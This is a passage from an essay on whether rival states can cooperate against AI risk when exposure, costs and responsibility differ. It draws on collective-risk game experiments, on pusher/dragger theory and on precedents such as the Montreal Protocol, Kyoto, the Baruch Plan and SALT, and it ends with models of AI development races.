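Milder dangers can produce a different result. If A would lose only 5 from a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks and B would lose 30, A would welcome the attacks at any k above 0.2. Unequal exposure is therefore most likely to block agreement on dangers that one side could easily survive.

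A state can also reduce its own exposure. If A spent money on protecting its power grid and hospitals and cut its possible loss from 60 to 20, its benefit from joint action would only equal the 2 it paid to take part. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse et al., 2026) describes the general problem, in which people buy protection for themselves, the shared danger remains, and existing inequalities get worse.

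### When the disaster would destroy both

If the disaster would destroy both states, this gap closes. In the table below, a loss of 100 means a state loses everything. The last two rows add differences that remain even when both states are equally exposed.

| Situation | A's gain | B's gain | Value to A when k is 1.5 | Side payment A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A would lose 60 and B would lose 100 | 4 | 8 | −2 | 0.5 |
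| Each would lose 100 | 8 | 8 | 8 | None |
| Each would lose 100, but A pays 6 and B pays 2 | 4 | 8 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Each would lose 100 and pays 2, but the deal also shifts 3 from A to B by letting B catch up in technology | 5 | 11 | −4 | 1 |

In the third row, A has as much to fear as B but still refuses, because its share of the work costs more. In the last row, the costs are equal, but A gives up part of a technological lead. Even if both states feared extinction, they would still have to settle who closes more laboratories and what happens to the leader's advantage.

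A more effective agreement can settle these disputes. If joint action cut the risk by 20 points instead of 10, the value to A would rise from −2 to 8 in the third row and from −4 to 6 in the last. In the first row it would stay at −2, because B would benefit so much more from the added safety that the wider gap would cancel A's extra gain. At this k, a large enough benefit can make up for unequal costs when exposure is equal, but not for unequal exposure.

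### Pushers and draggers

In 1994, the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta used the same two quantities, exposure and cost, to predict which countries would support strict environmental agreements. They restate their classification in *National Self-interest* (2002).

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of action** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost of action** | Dragger | Intermediate |

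Pushers demand strict rules and draggers resist them. Bystanders have little reason to act, though they would lose little by it. Intermediates have good reason to act but would have to sacrifice a lot. In the first row of the model's results, B is a pusher and A is a bystander. A state that feared AI but was home to most of the leading developers would be an intermediate.

The predictions held up well for the ozone layer and less well for acid rain. The pushers on acid rain behaved as expected, but most other countries were passive whatever their category. When the political scientist Ian Rowlands applied the classification to climate policy in 1995, 11 of 24 countries acted as it predicted. Interviews with experts in five industrialized countries, which Yasuko Kawashima published in 1997, suggest that the predictions failed partly because political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and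 Japan had pushed for emissions cuts regardless of the costs or the evidence of harm.

The classification does not include k. It assumes that each government weighs its own damage against its own costs, so the cases it explains can be understood without concern for relative gains. But few of these countries were military rivals, and cutting sulfur emissions gave a country's neighbors no obvious strategic advantage.

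Perceived exposure matters as much as actual exposure. West Germany changed its acid rain policy in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged. Finland was willing to pay to clean up pollution in neighboring parts of Russia because it suffered from that pollution. This is an example of the model's side payment, in which the more exposed country pays the one causing the harm.

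Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that their categories become less reliable when countries differ little in vulnerability or cost. If an AI disaster would threaten all countries equally, their scheme could use only cost to separate countries that push for limits from those that resist.

### Asking more of the state that causes the danger

If A's companies do most of the dangerous work, any effective agreement has to ask more of A, whether or not A is to blame. Many people also think that whoever causes a problem should pay to fix it. Poor countries make this argument in climate talks. Banuri, Nguyen and Sergenti (2025), in *Climate Change Negotiations Under the Shadow of History*, report that the poorest billion people have produced less than 1 percent of past greenhouse gas emissions. Rich countries can reply that they did not know their emissions would change the climate, and that emerging and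 developing economies have emitted more than rich countries since about 2000. A leader in AI would find it hard to claim that it did not know, since researchers have been warning of the dangers for years. It could still argue that others would soon be adding as much to the danger.

With AI, the work that adds to the danger often also produces the lead, so demanding that A do most of the stopping also means demanding that it give up the most advantage. B would make the same demand whether it feared a disaster, wanted time to catch up, or both. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found similarly mixed motives in environmental talks, where countries with pollution-control technology to sell favored stricter rules.

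B could make its demand more believable by offering to pay part of A's costs, or by promising to accept the same limits once its own systems became as capable. It could also agree to measures that made A's laboratories safer without slowing them down, such as better protection against theft. If B rejected every alternative that left A's lead intact, A would have good reason to suspect B's motives. But A might also claim to be suspicious as an excuse to refuse the demand.

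### Experiments on shared risk

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game that many researchers have since used to study these problems. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reaches €120, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it falls short, they face a known risk of losing all of that money.

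A player who contributes an equal share of €20 in a successful group ends with €20. One who contributes nothing in a failing group can expect €4 if the risk of loss is 90 percent, €20 if it is 50 percent and €36 if it is 10 percent. About half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, and most of the others came close, but groups facing the two lower risks generally failed. Strangers facing a shared danger cooperated only when contributing nothing had a clearly lower expected payoff than contributing an equal share. This suggests that, to cooperate, two governments need to agree that an AI disaster is likely as well as terrible.

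*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) added inequality to this game, with 240 students in Germany and a 50 percent risk of loss. The computer set the contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups it took €2 a round from everyone, and in unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. When players began choosing for themselves, the "poor" ones therefore had €28 left and the "rich" ones still had €40. In some groups, players could twice make non-binding announcements of what they planned to give.

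| | Equal groups that reached the target | Unequal groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| **No announcements** | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| **Announcements** | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups in each condition, the drop from five successes to two could easily be due to chance. The players' choices are more informative. The rich had more to lose because a disaster would take whatever a player had left. If everyone gave €2 in each remaining round, a poor player would end up with €14, the same as they could expect from giving nothing and risking disaster. A rich player would end up with €26, compared with an expected €20 from giving nothing. The poor could therefore gain from cooperating only if the rich gave more, much as B had to pay A.

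In successful groups, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end of the game, rich and poor players in the successful groups had given about the same in total, while in the failed groups the poor had given about €18 each and the rich about €13. When asked about fairness, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should give more in the rounds they controlled.

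Other experiments separate exposure from wealth. In *Collective Risk and Distributional Equity in Climate Change Bargaining* (Mahajan, Kline and Tingley, 2021), pairs of American students each hold 100 and take turns proposing how to split a cost of 100. After every rejected offer, there is a one in four chance that bargaining ends and both players face the risk of losing everything. In equal pairs, that risk starts at 20 percent and rises by 10 points with each rejection. In unequal pairs, one player's risk starts at 5 percent and rises by only 5 points.

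A less exposed player has less to lose by waiting. If players cared only about their expected earnings, equal pairs would reach a deal in the fourth round and unequal pairs in the sixth. Real players usually settled sooner, but the odds that a player accepted the first offer were about half as high in unequal pairs as in equal ones. The less exposed players made more generous offers instead of exploiting their position. Unequal exposure can therefore hinder a deal even when the safer side is not trying to take advantage.

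The evidence from larger groups is less discouraging. *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, by Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, reports an experiment in which groups of four people with £10 each had to collect £24. If a group failed, two members had a 50 percent chance of losing their remaining money and the other two had a 90 percent chance. The safer players could expect to keep £5 if they gave nothing and the group failed, but only £4 if they gave a fair share of £6 and the group succeeded. Yet they gave £5.18 on average and the others gave £5.54, a difference that was not statistically significant.

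How people came by their exposure mattered more. When a lottery decided it, 76 percent of groups reached the target, compared with only 40 percent when the better scorers on an arithmetic test got the lower risk. A government that believes it earned its safety through good policy may be less willing to help one that it thinks neglected its defenses. The experiment had no groups with equal exposure, so we can't tell from it whether unequal exposure itself made success less likely. Malthouse and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Reindl in 2022, in which groups with unequal exposure succeeded as often as groups with equal exposure, although the more exposed players gave more.

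Banuri and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Robert May and Stuart West varied both wealth and risk. Inequality became a serious problem when the poorer players also faced the greater risk. The richer players then contributed less, and groups often failed. In Tavoni and colleagues' game, by contrast, the richer players had the most to lose. The United States and China are both rich enough to pay for protection, so this problem is more of a worry for poorer countries that can't easily defend themselves against the misuse of AI systems built elsewhere.

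### Experiments on responsibility

In Banuri and colleagues' own experiment, students at a British university first earned 250 tokens as a "poor" country or 1,000 as a "rich" one. They could then do extra work, which paid the rich twice as much per task. Each group had two rich and two poor players. Groups that earned more than average from the extra work faced a 90 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each member 200 tokens. The players chatted for two minutes about how much each should pay to reduce that chance.

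Nobody knew during the extra work that it could cause harm. Afterward, the researchers told only some of the groups about the connection.

| | Groups that did not know the cause | Groups that knew the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Average contribution by poor players** | 50.5 tokens | 37.6 tokens |
| **Average contribution by rich players** | 96.1 tokens | 122.2 tokens |
| **Average chance of disaster after contributions** | 43.5% | 41.5% |

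Information about responsibility shifted the burden onto rich players but barely changed the danger. Conversations also became more hostile. The increase in rich players' burden is only weakly significant once the analysis accounts for repeated decisions by the same person, so this shift is less certain than it appears from the averages.

Unequal responsibility did more harm in a 2018 experiment by Reuben Kline and colleagues, which Banuri and colleagues also review. Some players could collect money for ten rounds and others only for the last five, and everyone knew that collecting it would make the later disaster harder to prevent. The early starters took 65 percent of what they could, while the latecomers took 85 percent. These groups then had more trouble averting disaster than groups in which the researchers had simply assigned unequal wealth. Latecomers said afterward that they had given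 less because the setup was unfair. Players in this experiment could not talk to each other, unlike those in Banuri and colleagues' experiment.

Paying more did not make a responsible player vulnerable to the others in either experiment. A rich player who gave up 26 extra tokens lost only the tokens. A state that slowed its AI development would also give its rival a chance to catch up, so it would probably be less willing to accept the extra burden.

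### Exaggerating a threat to keep one's rank

A shared threat can draw effort away from competition within a group, so whoever is ahead may want the others to overestimate the threat. In *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, Barclay and Benard (2013) tested this with groups of three.

In each round, one player held a privileged position and received 80 lab dollars, while the other two received 50 each. Players could keep their money or put it into a common fund, which grew by half before the group shared it equally. The group also faced a risk of failure, which would wipe out everyone's earnings for that round and the one before. Each dollar in the fund cut the risk by half a percentage point. But if the other two players together kept more money than the privileged player, one of them took over the privileged position.

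Before contributing, players could pay to change the risk announced to the group. Each dollar moved the announced risk by 5 points but left the real risk unchanged. Top players spent an average of $2 a round on raising it, and the others spent $0.45. The top player's $2 added 10 points, which led the other two players to contribute about $3.10 more between them. The top player's share of that extra money was only about $1.55, less than the $2 spent, so any net gain had to come from a lower risk of failure and a more secure position.

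In their second study, Barclay and Benard compared this contest with a version in which chance decided who took over the top position. Top players spent $1.85 on exaggeration when they had to defend their position and $1.33 when chance decided, which was still more than the other players spent. The effect of rank was weaker in a third study, where top players exaggerated significantly more than the rest only when they could also decide how to divide the group's earnings.

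A country that led in AI could exaggerate the danger, hoping that a frightened rival would move its engineers from building more capable systems to making existing ones safe. But if the leader also caused most of the danger, its warnings would invite demands that it stop first. A leader would therefore gain most by exaggerating dangers that other countries would have to prevent, such as the release of powerful models by less careful developers.

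Rivals that understand this incentive may dismiss honest warnings too. Barclay and Benard expect people to grow skeptical after repeated false alarms, and to suffer for it if a later alarm is real. A government can protect itself better than the players, who never learned the true risk, because it can ask its own scientists to check a rival's claims.

### From players to governments

Most of the people in these experiments were students playing for small sums. Mahajan and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that students on average sometimes behave much as political elites do, and that elites share many of the public's biases. But an official who concedes too much can lose an election or a job, and has to defend the decision to people who took no part in the negotiations.

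The games also differ from world politics in what players can do with their winnings. In most of them, a player who finishes with more money can't use it against the others, so players have none of the reasons Powell gave for worrying about a partner's gains. In Barclay and Benard's game, however, the money players kept helped them win or hold the top position, and they still competed for it despite the shared danger. In the second study, players contributed an average of 38 percent of what they had when they competed for that position and 50 percent when chance decided it. Groups failed in 24 percent of rounds with competition and 15 percent without it.

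That result supports Grieco's prediction but not necessarily his explanation. The top position was worth an extra 30 lab dollars a round, so a player who cared only about their own earnings also had reason to compete for it. Powell would expect the same behavior, since what one player kept could make another lose their position.

Most of these games also make cooperation easier by telling players exactly how much they must contribute to be safe. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the fear of crossing a known threshold makes collective action almost certain, but cooperation collapses when people don't know where the threshold is. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be does not have this effect. Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before its developers lose control of it, or how much safety work would prevent that. Groups in the laboratory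 therefore probably did better than governments would when facing AI risk.

Governments have some advantages over the players. They can negotiate for years, inspect each other's facilities and offer concessions on issues unrelated to the danger. In most of these games, a player could compensate a partner only by contributing more to the common fund, but a state that wanted its rival to accept limits on AI could offer it lower tariffs.

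## What states did about earlier shared dangers

Governments have bargained over shared dangers many times, with far more at stake than the players in these experiments had. The loss of the ozone layer, climate change, nuclear weapons and Covid-19 all threatened states that were rivals in trade or in war. The four cases differ in who was more exposed, who was more responsible and how the proposed terms dealt with both, so they help show when officials compare their gains with their rivals' and when that comparison stops them from agreeing.

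### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy this ozone. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to stop altogether.

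The countries most exposed to ozone loss were largely the ones most responsible for it. The ozone layer thins most at high latitudes, and fair-skinned people get skin cancer most easily, so Europe, North America and Australia were at high risk. Rich countries also made most of the CFCs that caused the damage, so the governments that had to act were protecting their own citizens.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated how much the cuts would benefit Americans, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

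| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |
| All members of the treaty cut | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

The United States would have gained far more than it lost from the treaty even if every other country had been a free rider. Its support therefore isn't evidence of how much American officials cared about gaps between countries' gains.

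European officials wondered who would gain more from limits on CFCs. The European Community was the largest producer of CFCs and exported about a third of its output. When DuPont, the leading American producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, some Europeans suspected that American companies had substitutes ready and that Washington wanted to help them take over Europe's markets. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described this suspicion in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). The suspicion was mistaken, since DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s.

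In the mid-1980s negotiations over CFCs, the United States and the European Community each gave the other reason for suspicion by proposing limits it already met. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and wanted everyone else to do the same. The Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which would have constrained it little because its factories had plenty of unused capacity.

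The final terms roughly preserved the competitors' relative positions, since each country cut CFCs by the same percentage from its own 1986 level. The Soviet Union, still America's main military rival, got permission to finish CFC plants already in its five-year plan. A gap in CFC production had little military value, so under Grieco's conditions this was an easy concession.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries, which had done less to damage the ozone layer, ten more years to comply. China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. It had up to $240 million for its first three years, with part reserved for China and India in case they joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

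*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, argues that poorer countries could have demanded more in these negotiations, and that the grace period made the agreement unstable. A country that spends ten years building up a CFC industry has more to lose by closing it. China stopped its official production on schedule, but in the 2010s factories in eastern China began making a banned CFC illegally. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected the gas, and emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

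### Kyoto and the exemption for China

Exposure to climate change matches responsibility for it much less closely. E-IR, a website on international relations, points out that the rich industrial countries did most to create the problem and will probably suffer less from it than poor countries. Governments responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The legal scholar Christopher Stone (2004) explains that it calls on every country to cooperate but assigns more of the burden to some, usually the rich.

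In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Five months later, negotiators in Kyoto agreed on a protocol that set limits only for industrial countries. China had no limit, while the United States had to bring its emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level. Barrett reported a projection that American emissions would be 4 percent above the 1990 level by 2000.

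President Clinton said he would not submit the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate without "meaningful participation from key developing countries". President Bush rejected it in 2001, complaining that it exempted China and India and would hurt the American economy.

Vezirgiannidou's *The Kyoto Agreement and the pursuit of relative gains* (2008) connects these negotiations to Grieco's argument. China was growing fast, and a treaty that raised energy costs in the United States but not in China could have helped China catch up. But the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it benefits of about $12 billion. At those figures, it would have refused even if it had given no weight to relative gains (a k of zero).

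The demand for Chinese limits also fits every theory, because such limits would have slowed climate change, stopped China from free riding and kept factories from moving there. Orgland's master's dissertation, *Understanding the problem of relative gains in international climate change negotiations* (2020), argues that the unequal burden directly set off concern about relative gains. But a government that objects to paying more than others may only want to lower its own costs.

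According to *Politicization Conflicts in Global Climate Governance*, developed countries wrote down their own targets in the final hours of the negotiations and handed them to the treaty's secretariat without further discussion among governments, so the negotiations don't look like a careful comparison of gains.

Domestic politics may better explain why the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about the decision. The interviewees gave most support to the explanation that the Clinton administration had given up on winning Senate approval and wanted an agreement that would make it look climate-friendly. They gave less support to the explanations that other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing, or that Europeans preferred a more ambitious treaty without the Americans.

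The Kyoto Protocol survived because the European Union offered other countries benefits that had little to do with the climate. The treaty could take effect only if industrial countries with at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions ratified it. The United States had 36 percent, so without it, countries with about 86 percent of the rest had to join. This gave Russia a veto. Russia's emissions had collapsed along with its industry, so meeting its target would cost almost nothing, but it ratified only after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. McLean and Stone found that European countries ratified together and offered most other participants incentives such as membership in the European Union.

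The United States later accepted a very uneven bargain with China. In November 2014 Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced climate targets under which the United States would cut its emissions by at least 26 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, while China's would stop rising around 2030. Both countries then joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own target. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave, saying the agreement was more about "other countries gaining a financial advantage over the United States" than about the climate.

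China was much the same rival in 2017 as in 2014, and the gap between Chinese and US obligations had not changed. The difference was who governed in Washington, as it was in Mastanduno's study of the US response to Japan, which found officials split. If k can change this much with an election, a state can't count on its rival to keep tolerating a gap.

### Why the ozone treaty worked better

The simplest explanation for the difference is that the United States, the country that mattered most, had much more to gain relative to the costs from protecting the ozone layer than from limiting climate change. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, concludes that the United States will not join a climate treaty until the perceived balance of costs and benefits improves significantly. In a response published with the article, Daniel Magraw objects that the comparison downplays important differences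 between the two problems and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis.

Frank Grundig's *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains* (2006) compares cooperation on climate change, the ozone layer and trade, and looks to relative gains for an explanation. Snidal had found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, but Grundig argued that this depends on cooperating states being able to keep the benefits from outsiders. States can limit tariff cuts to one another, but when they cut emissions they also help every rival that does not.

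This fits the success of trade agreements, whose benefits members can keep from outsiders, and the trouble over climate. States did cooperate to protect the ozone layer, even though outsiders benefit from that as they do from a stable climate. But the returns were enormous, and the Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

Such a penalty would help in the earlier example, where two partners each gained 1 from an agreement and an outsider gained 3, which made the agreement worthless to partners with an r of 0.5. Suppose the partners impose a trade ban that cuts the outsider's gain by 2.5, to 0.5, without reducing their own. The agreement is then worth about 0.6 to each partner. The outsider would also do better to join than to free ride, as long as it could then gain 1 like the others.

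Side payments were also much smaller for ozone than for climate change. In 2009, rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for poorer countries' climate policies, several hundred times the ozone fund's annual budget. In *Neoclassical realism and international climate change politics* (2014), Mark Purdon argues that such transfers may make states worry about relative gains and lead some to save their resources for future needs at home. A side payment can therefore create a new objection to a bargain, especially if the recipient is a rival.

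### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union was exposed to them and could not yet threaten American cities in return. American officials knew this would not last. In June their representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear work, from the uranium mines onward. The authority would inspect every country, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working.

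Moscow saw this as a plan to make the American lead permanent. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and abandon its bomb project first, and trust the Americans to disarm later. Even after all bombs were gone, American scientists would still know how to build one, so if the agreement collapsed, the United States could rearm long before the Soviet Union could catch up.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order, with states banning and destroying the bombs first and settling the details of inspection afterward. Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. The United Nations commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

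This case fits Grieco's theory best, because the gap was in military power and the two sides were becoming enemies. Another plausible explanation is that Stalin, who in August 1945 had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, was unwilling to stop on any terms, which Oye calls Deadlock. Baruch had also added the rule on vetoes to an earlier American draft, although Moscow was very unlikely to accept the rule.

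### The arms talks of 1969–72

By 1969 each superpower had built enough weapons to destroy the other. The two were almost equally exposed to this danger and responsible for it, so the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) are a good test of whether a shared danger makes states stop comparing gains.

The talks produced a treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Such defenses can make war more likely, because a country with good ones could strike first and then stop the missiles its victim had left to fire back. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that American officials supported limits for conflicting reasons. State Department officials thought ABMs were dangerous whoever had them. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought American electronics would produce the better system, and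 wanted to hold the Soviets back until Congress was ready to pay for it.

Laird proposed a system with 12 sites in March 1969. That August, the Senate funded the first phase, with two sites, only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard then favored a treaty that would keep the Soviets to the same low level, and in April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side. The Soviets accepted the idea. But when senators seemed more willing to pay, the Defense Department insisted instead on four American sites for every Soviet one.

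The negotiators argued over this for most of a year, and the Americans lowered their demand to two American sites for one Soviet site. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, concluded that the Soviets would accept only equality, and the treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites. Kissinger had told Nixon three years earlier that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

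Laird and other officials who wanted ABMs accepted equal limits because they expected the United States to be ahead later. The ABM Treaty allowed some testing, placed no limits on laboratory research and let either party withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. It gave officials who feared ABMs immediate limits, while those who wanted them got time to improve the technology. The United States withdrew in 2002. Rival states can reach agreement in a similar way. If each expects to gain more than the other in the long run, both may sign even though both compare gains.

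Rival states may also count different things. A separate agreement of 1972 let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missile launchers against America's 1,054, while the United States had more bombers and could put several warheads on one missile. Senator Henry Jackson objected to the numbers, and Congress asked that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In a similar exchange under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific.

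In a later book on SALT, Maurer argues that a central American purpose was to steer the competition toward areas where the United States was stronger. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes a group of recent scholars who also think Washington was far more competitive in these talks than older accounts suggest. Other historians emphasize different motives. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the American official Paul Nitze, reports that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal as part of their broader effort to improve relations with Moscow. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy* adds that a state may use such a deal to divide its adversaries.

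Nixon may have had other aims, but the four-to-one proposal is hard to explain without some concern for relative gains. That concern delayed the treaty and shaped its terms but did not prevent it.

### When inspection helps the inspector

Most arms races never end in a treaty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle is inspection. A state will not sign unless it can tell whether its rival is cheating, but an inspector who looks for banned weapons may also see how to attack the base or how weak the rival's other forces are. A treaty therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns than keep the agreement.

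Suppose state A inspects state B under an agreement worth 10 to A. B will comply only if it has at least a 60 percent chance of getting caught when it cheats. The last two columns of the table show what A could gain by breaking the agreement and using B's secrets. The numbers are invented.

| What B allows | Chance that A catches B cheating | Value of secrets if few are nearby | Value of secrets if many are nearby |
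|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Visits with notice | 50% | 2 | 8 |
| Visits anywhere at any time | 80% | 5 | 20 |

Only inspections allowed anywhere at any time would catch enough cheating. If B has few secrets near the inspected sites, A would gain 5 by exploiting them and 10 by keeping the agreement, so the agreement holds. If B has many secrets there, A would rather exploit them, so B refuses to let the inspectors in. If A could reliably monitor the weapons by satellite, neither state would need inspectors.

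In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible without such secrets, however tempting it is to cheat. If A could see everything, it would notice at once when B started to arm, and would be no worse off than if the two had never made a deal. Until B armed, both would save the cost of an arms race.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They could not agree on limits for aircraft and armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly stocked its forces were. In the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT succeeded a few years later, after satellites made it possible to count missiles from space.

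Iraq suffered the most for resisting inspectors. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and what inspectors saw at those sites could have aided that effort. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

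States can sometimes redesign inspections to reveal less. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not accept such inspections itself. The final treaty of 1987 allowed far more limited inspections, and a sensor at one factory could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

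Coe and Vaynman reject the claim that a wish for superiority alone can block a deal, because a state that wants to be ahead should still prefer to get there cheaply. But their own explanation depends on a relative gain, the advantage that inspection gives the inspector. This is close to Powell's argument that a gap in gains matters when a state can turn it into military force. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst for technologies with close civilian equivalents, such as cyber weapons. AI is likely to be at least as difficult, because an inspector who examined a rival's system closely enough to judge its dangers could also learn how to build a better one.

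### Covid-19

Covid-19 threatened the United States and China at the same time, and neither could benefit much from the virus spreading in the other. Officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019. In February 2020, when the epidemic was much worse in China than in the United States, the American government helped fly almost 18 tons of donated medical supplies to China.

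Relations between China and the United States worsened as COVID-19 spread to America. In March 2020 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". The United Nations Security Council took until July to support a worldwide ceasefire, largely because the two governments could not agree on whether to mention the World Health Organization (WHO). By then Trump had announced that the United States would leave the WHO, which he accused China of controlling.

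The two countries' exposure to Covid-19 changed over time. The United States reported more than a million deaths. China reported only a few thousand until late 2022, when it lifted its strict controls and a huge wave of infections followed. The American government offered China vaccines that worked better than China's own, and the European Union offered free doses. China declined, saying it had the situation under control.

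China refused free vaccines, which a government that was only free riding would have taken. The refusal is evidence of another motive. America would have gained very little if China had accepted, so fear of America's relative gains is a less likely motive than national pride or reluctance to admit to the Chinese public that foreign vaccines were better.

The dispute over who was responsible did more harm. China had the records that could help establish whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory accident, but it had good reasons not to share them. The state of Missouri sued China in April 2020, and Trump later said China should pay $10 trillion in reparations. In July 2021 China rejected a WHO plan for further study that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Four years later, a WHO advisory group still lacked the data it needed to rule out either explanation.

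Withholding the records let China avoid blame and possible financial liability but gave it no lead over the United States, so Grieco's formula doesn't cover this problem. A state whose developers had caused an AI accident would have the same incentive to stay silent, even if both sides had promised to report such accidents.

### The four dangers compared

| Case | More exposed | More responsible | Did officials compare gains? | How the terms dealt with inequality |
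|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Mostly rich countries | Rich countries | Yes, over export markets | Equal percentage cuts, with a grace period and a fund for poorer countries |
| Climate (Kyoto) | Mostly poor countries | Rich countries, with China's share rising | Probably, but high costs alone could explain the American refusal | Limits for industrial countries only |
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | The Soviet Union at first | The United States | Very likely | The United States would disarm last |
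| Missile defenses, 1969–72 | Both about equally | Both about equally | Yes | Equal numbers, with room for research and a right to withdraw |
| Covid-19 | China at first, then the United States, then China again | Disputed | Little sign of it | The two governments never agreed on joint terms |

Officials compared gains in both of the negotiations that succeeded, so comparing gains does not by itself prevent a deal. The comparisons did the most damage in 1946, when one side had a military lead and the terms let it keep that lead the longest. Unequal exposure seems to have mattered less than who had to stop first. The United States and the Soviet Union were about equally exposed in 1969 and still haggled over every site. The ozone treaty succeeded even though ultraviolet light was a much greater danger to Norwegians than to Nigerians.

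These cases differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure what caused the difference. The ozone treaty cost its members little, its benefits were huge, and CFCs had little to do with military power. Any one of these might be enough to explain the difference. Historians also have better evidence about American motives than about Soviet or Chinese ones, because they have far better access to American records.

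Scholars tend to study famous treaties and failures, and may overlook dangers that rivals dealt with quietly, such as smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against the disease in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States supplied money and experts, and smallpox was gone by the end of the 1970s. The campaign didn't require either superpower to give up anything its rival could use against it.

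## Whether the AI danger is large enough to outweigh the prize

A state that held back from advanced AI might lose the race to build it, a much larger sacrifice than donating vaccine. It would hold back only if it thought the danger outweighed the prize. Researchers have tried to work out how large the danger would have to be, using models in which rivals choose between speed and safety.

### Trading safety for speed

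Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams competing to build a powerful AI system choose how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so each is tempted to take less, especially if the teams are hostile and know a lot about each other's progress. But the model can't show whether the danger outweighs the prize because, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), it assumes that a disaster is no worse than complete defeat by a rival.

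Knowing a rival's progress can also make a race safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2024) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut more corners when they discover they are nearly level. A state that knows too little may overestimate its rival and spend too much on speed. Races in the model are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.

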